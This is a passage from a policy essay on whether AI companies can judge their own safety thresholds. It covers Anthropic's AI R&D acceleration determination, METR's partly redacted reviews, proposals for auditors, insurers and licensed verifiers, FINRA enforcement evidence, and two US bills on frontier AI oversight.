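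METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. It also thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

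The uncertainty in the estimate was much larger than its distance from the threshold, so Anthropic had to choose which side to report. It chose the side on which its rules required less of it, though it did at least say that it was less sure than before.

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a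 figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Hobbes's remark that nobody can be obliged to trust an interested arbitrator does not apply to METR in the same way,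 but the public still has to trust an assessment it cannot fully check.

Anthropic also set the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, though it made no redactions. For the November work, METR could at least say where important evidence was missing.

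Anthropic published its ruling in its prospectus as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's assessment, it already had. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these last two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

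### Ruling against oneself

People tend to believe an admission more readily than a denial, and Anthropic's determination is some evidence that its process can produce an unwelcome answer. The evidence is weaker because METR published first, although the warning of 2 November came before METR's report. It is also weaker because the determination appeared in a prospectus, and investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of one.

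The answer may not have been very unwelcome either. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI. If he is right, the company is giving investors partly good news when it tells them that AI is speeding up the research.

The ruling also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the company's old promise, which barred it from continuing to train or deploy a model over a threshold without adequate safeguards. The current framework calls for work on security, monitoring of AI use inside the company, and an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold. Even the review requirement may not apply yet, because Anthropic's ruling was about future models and the company says its newest one has not crossed the threshold.

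A pause in development is better evidence, because a company that pauses risks falling behind its competitors. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. But OpenAI's leaders also decide when the safeguards are good enough to resume. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) records that OpenAI denied having disbanded it. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the reorganisation mattered.

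### Google DeepMind's ruling on itself

Google DeepMind has applied similar thresholds to itself. According to FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, the company's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as "not reached". In October 2026, FutureSearch judged that the company was well short of both, and put the chance that it would report crossing one before the end of 2027 at about 31%. That forecast draws on the company's own description, so it is not an independent check.

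The ruling may well be right, but it depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. If AI did a large share of the work on each new model while the overall pace stayed the same, Anthropic's July definition would not count that as a crossing. A company with such a rule could therefore truthfully report that it had crossed no threshold while relying heavily on AI to build its next models. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which does not commit it to letting anyone check.

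### Marking their own homework

People who apply the maxim to AI companies mostly do so without quoting the Latin. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in a speech in October 2023 that we should not rely on the companies "marking their own homework", because they have incentives to build the best models quickest. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They drew on their experience of voting to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

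Anthropic largely agrees with the principle. It says in its framework that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and "determine which such arguments are adequate". It therefore defends judging itself on the ground that suitable judges do not exist yet, which is close to the rule of necessity.

The companies' best argument is that their own staff have the expertise. Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing risk reports of this kind, and METR needed the company's researchers to explain its internal figures. But a small METR team reached a conclusion within eleven weeks, and Anthropic's own determination five days later was broadly in line with it, which suggests that outsiders lack access more than skill. Part of the decision is also not technical. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports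 whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits", and Dworkin's objection that biologists had no special competence in ethics or economics applies equally to a chief executive weighing benefits to the world.

The companies also say that the rules have to change quickly. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since September 2023, and anyone who had fixed the details in that first year would have got many of them wrong. But quick revision also makes it easy for a company to make changes that suit it. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version of its framework extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers the standard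 had to withstand. It said the risks at that level did not warrant protection against those insiders. Neither explanation is implausible, but a company is under less pressure from a rule if it can rewrite the rule shortly before it has to comply or shortly after it has failed to.

Finally, the companies disclose failures themselves. Anthropic published the missed deadline and admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. This is better than what happened at UCSF, where the university investigated a laboratory's use of an uncertified plasmid only after rumours spread. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the August report with "a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming", that the company did not have to reveal. His praise depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic also judged for itself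 that the lapses of 2024 had posed minimal risk, and no one else ruled on them.

### How far the comparison with Asilomar holds

Like the recombinant DNA researchers, AI developers raised the alarm about their own work, claimed the expertise to manage its dangers and wrote the first rules, while those who would bear the risk had little say. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, much as Berg and his colleagues had called for a pause in 1974. The biologists, however, stopped their experiments before arguing about the rules.

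The recombinant DNA scientists also had far less money at stake than AI companies do. The Stanford patent was worrying partly because it was unusual. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had $895.4 billion in computing commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It can hardly meet those commitments without continuing to sell better models. In *Ward*, the Supreme Court worried about a mayor whose town depended on the fines he imposed, though the sums were smaller than Anthropic's.

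Biologists also competed fiercely, as Gilbert's trip to Porton Down shows, but under common rules. Each AI company writes its own rules, and Anthropic gives its rivals' likely behaviour as a reason for promising less. NIH's committee also began meeting in public and publishing its records, whereas an AI company's evidence about its own progress is a trade secret that a competitor could use.

The largest difference from recombinant DNA is that NIH funded the university research and could withdraw the money, as it did from Martin Cline. No single funder has that power over the AI companies, and their investors profit from the same releases that the rules might delay. Genentech and Biogen are closer precedents than the university laboratories, because NIH had no such power over them either. Cambridge could still set terms for Biogen, because Biogen wanted a building there and the accident people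 feared would have happened in that building. But if a town refuses to let an AI company build a data centre, the company's models can still reach the town's residents.

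## Who could judge AI companies instead

Anyone who proposes an outside judge for AI companies must decide who appoints it, who pays it, who writes the test, what it may inspect, and whether it can stop a release. Most current proposals leave at least one of these powers with the company.

### The main designs

Audits are the option closest to current practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check the companies' safety and security claims against confidential evidence, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, gives the auditor more access and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth,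 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor could publish a damning report but could not block a model's release.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private bodies more authority. The government would set outcomes, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieved those outcomes. Companies would have to pay one of these regulators to oversee them. Hadfield and Clark think legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and that industry standards leave value judgements to unelected people. They expect competition between regulators to produce better methods of regulation.

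This depends on the government being able to tell which regulators are good. It can count car accidents or fraudulent bank transactions, but a careful regulator and a lax one might have identical records for years if the catastrophes they are meant to prevent have not happened.

Insurers could also judge AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory liability insurance because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. The Institute for Law and AI uses fire insurance to explain the incentive. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gains nothing from their safety. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood has more reason to invest in prevention because it benefits when any of the houses is safer.

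Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers of large models would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would reflect risk, and Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If effective compute alone set the fee, a careless developer would pay the same as a careful one that used the same amount.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme that would make each developer partly liable for its rivals' catastrophic failures, so that the companies would monitor one another. They might insure themselves jointly, as many large American law firms do. Rivals would have the expertise to judge one another, but they would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate each other's faults.

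Governments can test models themselves. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the US Commerce Department created a similar institute soon afterwards. Both began by testing models under voluntary agreements, which gave them no power to block a release. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Its independence would depend largely on who funded it.

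| | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | Who writes the test? | What may it see? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor (Brundage and colleagues) | The company, under terms that limit shopping around | The company, unless someone devises a better arrangement | The auditor, drawing on laws, industry practice and the company's own policies | Confidential records, systems and staff | No |
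| Licensed private regulator (Hadfield and Clark) | The company, from those the government licenses | The company | The government sets the outcome, the regulator the method | What the regulator requires for monitoring | It can penalise violations |
| Compulsory insurer | The company or the state, depending on the scheme | The company | The insurer or independent experts | What the insurer demands before giving cover | Indirectly, by refusing cover |
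| Government evaluator, under a voluntary agreement | The government | Taxpayers | The evaluator | What the company agrees to share | No |

### Choosing and paying the judge

AI Frontiers objects to licensing schemes in which developers select and pay the bodies that certify them. This arrangement can distort the verdict even without a bribe, because a verifier that fails a client's model may not get the next contract, and other clients may notice that it is strict. The risk is greater when there are few customers, as in the AI industry.

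Forbidding payment by results would remove the problem in *Tumey*, where the mayor earned money only if he convicted, but a verifier on a flat fee would still want the client to come back.

In American finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers, the firms and people who trade securities for themselves or others. Its rules also cover investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on selling shares. Broker-dealers have to join FINRA, and they fund it. It can fine its members or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

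In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, Tuch (2015) examined the penalties FINRA imposed between January 2008 and June 2013. He searched its monthly reports for terms related to investment banking, found about 500 cases, and read the underlying settlements and decisions. He counted only cases that ended in a penalty, because FINRA settles most cases without announcing them beforehand.

FINRA penalised 4,116 individuals in those five and a half years. Eighteen were investment bankers, and only ten of those had wronged clients. None of the penalties concerned advice on a public merger or a registered share offering, investment bankers' most important work. FINRA also penalised 1,645 firms, seven of them for misconduct by their investment bankers. Tuch does not count nine other firms that had failed to keep proper barriers around confidential information, because no banker had misused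 the information.

Tuch compares these small numbers with judgments of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many merger disputes. In one case the court found that bankers had "secretly and selfishly" manipulated the sale of their client. In another, the lead banker advising a company on its sale had not disclosed that he owned shares in the bidder. None of the bankers whom the court criticised had a disciplinary action on their FINRA record, so the small numbers don't necessarily mean that bankers behave well.

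In Tuch's argument about deterrence, if misconduct does 10 units of harm and the chance of a penalty is one in two, the penalty has to be 20 for the expected penalty to equal the harm. If the chance is one in a hundred, it has to be 1,000. FINRA's penalties were modest. For example, it fined one former JP Morgan banker $10,000 and suspended her for sixty days for not telling her employer about her private trading accounts.

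These results are bad for FINRA, but they don't show that industry funding was to blame. FINRA penalised thousands of other people whose industry also funded it. Tuch suggests other causes, including a lack of expertise in investment banking, narrow powers to demand evidence, vague rules, and deference towards an elite. He finds "no clear theoretical basis" for treating weak enforcement as an inevitable result of self-regulation, and he would keep the system and improve it. He also concludes, more tentatively, that outside judgment, through SEC enforcement and private lawsuits, did not make up for FINRA's weakness.

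FINRA is also an imperfect test because a broker-dealer can't replace it with a milder regulator, as an AI company could if it selected its own verifier. The study therefore offers little evidence about competition between judges, which is AI Frontiers' main worry about the AI proposals. It does suggest that one compulsory regulator isn't enough if it lacks the expertise or the will to confront its most powerful members.

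### Random assignment, pooled fees and licences

Somebody other than the company could choose its auditor and pay the auditor from a common fund. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

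The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. It is also easier to recheck a chimney than a judgement about whether a model is safe. But the experiment is good evidence that payment arrangements affect what auditors report, and that a regulator can change those arrangements without dismissing the auditors.

AI companies might object that random assignment would expose trade secrets to strangers, and few organisations yet have the skill to do the work. A regulator could draw lots among a few vetted firms. Brundage and colleagues do not commit to a payment model, but say people should "urgently" explore alternatives. They also want waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies.

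Licensing gives verifiers a reason not to go easy on their clients, because they could lose their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the accountants who audit public companies. The risk of losing accreditation will deter bad audits only if the overseer can discover them before a disaster reveals them.

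### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. As enacted, neither law requires an independent audit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it lets them do the testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, calls for independent evaluation but allows exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Of these three jurisdictions, only the EU has an outside judge that can both examine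 a model and order it off the market.

Some American states are experimenting with private verifiers. AI Frontiers reports that a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 lets a state department approve up to five of them. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. A California bill that would have offered such a shield failed.

### Two bills in Congress

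Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Under the bill, developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

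The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, as well as whether the company had kept to it. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not veto a report, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review in August.

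The developer would still choose its verifier. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of verification, relies on the government's power to revoke the licence of a verifier whose work turns out to be bad. The bill requires revocation if models the verifier approved prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act. But the bill also gives verifiers near-total immunity from lawsuits after a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main risk for a lax verifier.

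A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, also requires outside evaluations. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that Commerce could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute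 for Law and AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of roughly the scale defined in the FRONTIER Act. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

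Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53. Hashim says Anthropic's bill would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but he credits it with better provisions on company security and automated AI research.

Strictly applied, the maxim favours Anthropic's draft over the FRONTIER Act in one respect. Under the Act, the Secretary who suspended a model would also rule on the developer's first appeal, or appoint the officer who heard it. The developer could not go to court until the suspension became final, except to challenge the law's constitutionality. *Withrow* suggests that American courts would allow this arrangement, but a federal judge with no earlier decision in the case is more impartial.

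But that impartiality mainly protects the developer. The people at risk would depend on unlicensed evaluators whom the developer chose and paid, and would have to wait while the government built a case, even though a few days might matter. Anthropic's draft seems more careful to prevent bias against the company than bias in its favour.

### A company that drafts its own law

When a company drafts a bill, Congress decides whether to pass it, so the company is not judging anything. Companies and campaigners propose laws all the time, and AI companies know things that lawmakers need to hear. Applying the maxim here requires stretching Madison's comparison of legislators to judges to cover people who only advise legislators.

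There is still a conflict of interest, because whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else has to argue against. Anthropic was proposing who would evaluate it, who would pay the evaluators, and what the government would have to prove to stop it. Critics could not respond to the draft until it leaked.

Anthropic replied that the bill contained proposals it had publicly advocated since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Anthropic deserves credit for wanting binding rules at all, and its June proposals gave critics something to respond to. But it agreed to revise the wording because opponents saw the draft,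 which is a good reason to publish such drafts from the start.

### The interests of outsiders

Outside judges have interests of their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company. Jack Clark, who helped design regulatory markets, co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

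Insurers want to avoid paying claims, and they can do that without making anything safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems. Insurers that do cover AI may find it easier to charge for risk than to reduce it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* treats cyber insurance as a warning, because the market took about twenty years to mature and insurers still never learned to check whether customers had the safeguards they claimed. An insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that limit or a thousand times.

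Governments want tax revenue and economic growth, as Cambridge did when it courted Biogen. They also want their own country's companies to stay ahead, and they use the models themselves. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Secretary of Commerce could not suspend a model over another department's lawful use of it.

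Officials can also be too harsh on a company they dislike. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft partly because "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. If so, that helps explain why it insists on a court. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same danger by requiring written reasons, notice to Congress and eventual review by a court, which could overturn an order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary.

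Vermeule would say some violation of the maxim is unavoidable, since no available judge is fully disinterested. But these judges would not all err in the same direction. A verifier that wants repeat business will tend to be lenient, while an insurer facing a large claim has reason to be strict, at least up to the limit of the policy. A developer that needed both to approve would find it harder to exploit either one's weakness, although both would still depend on what the developer let them see.
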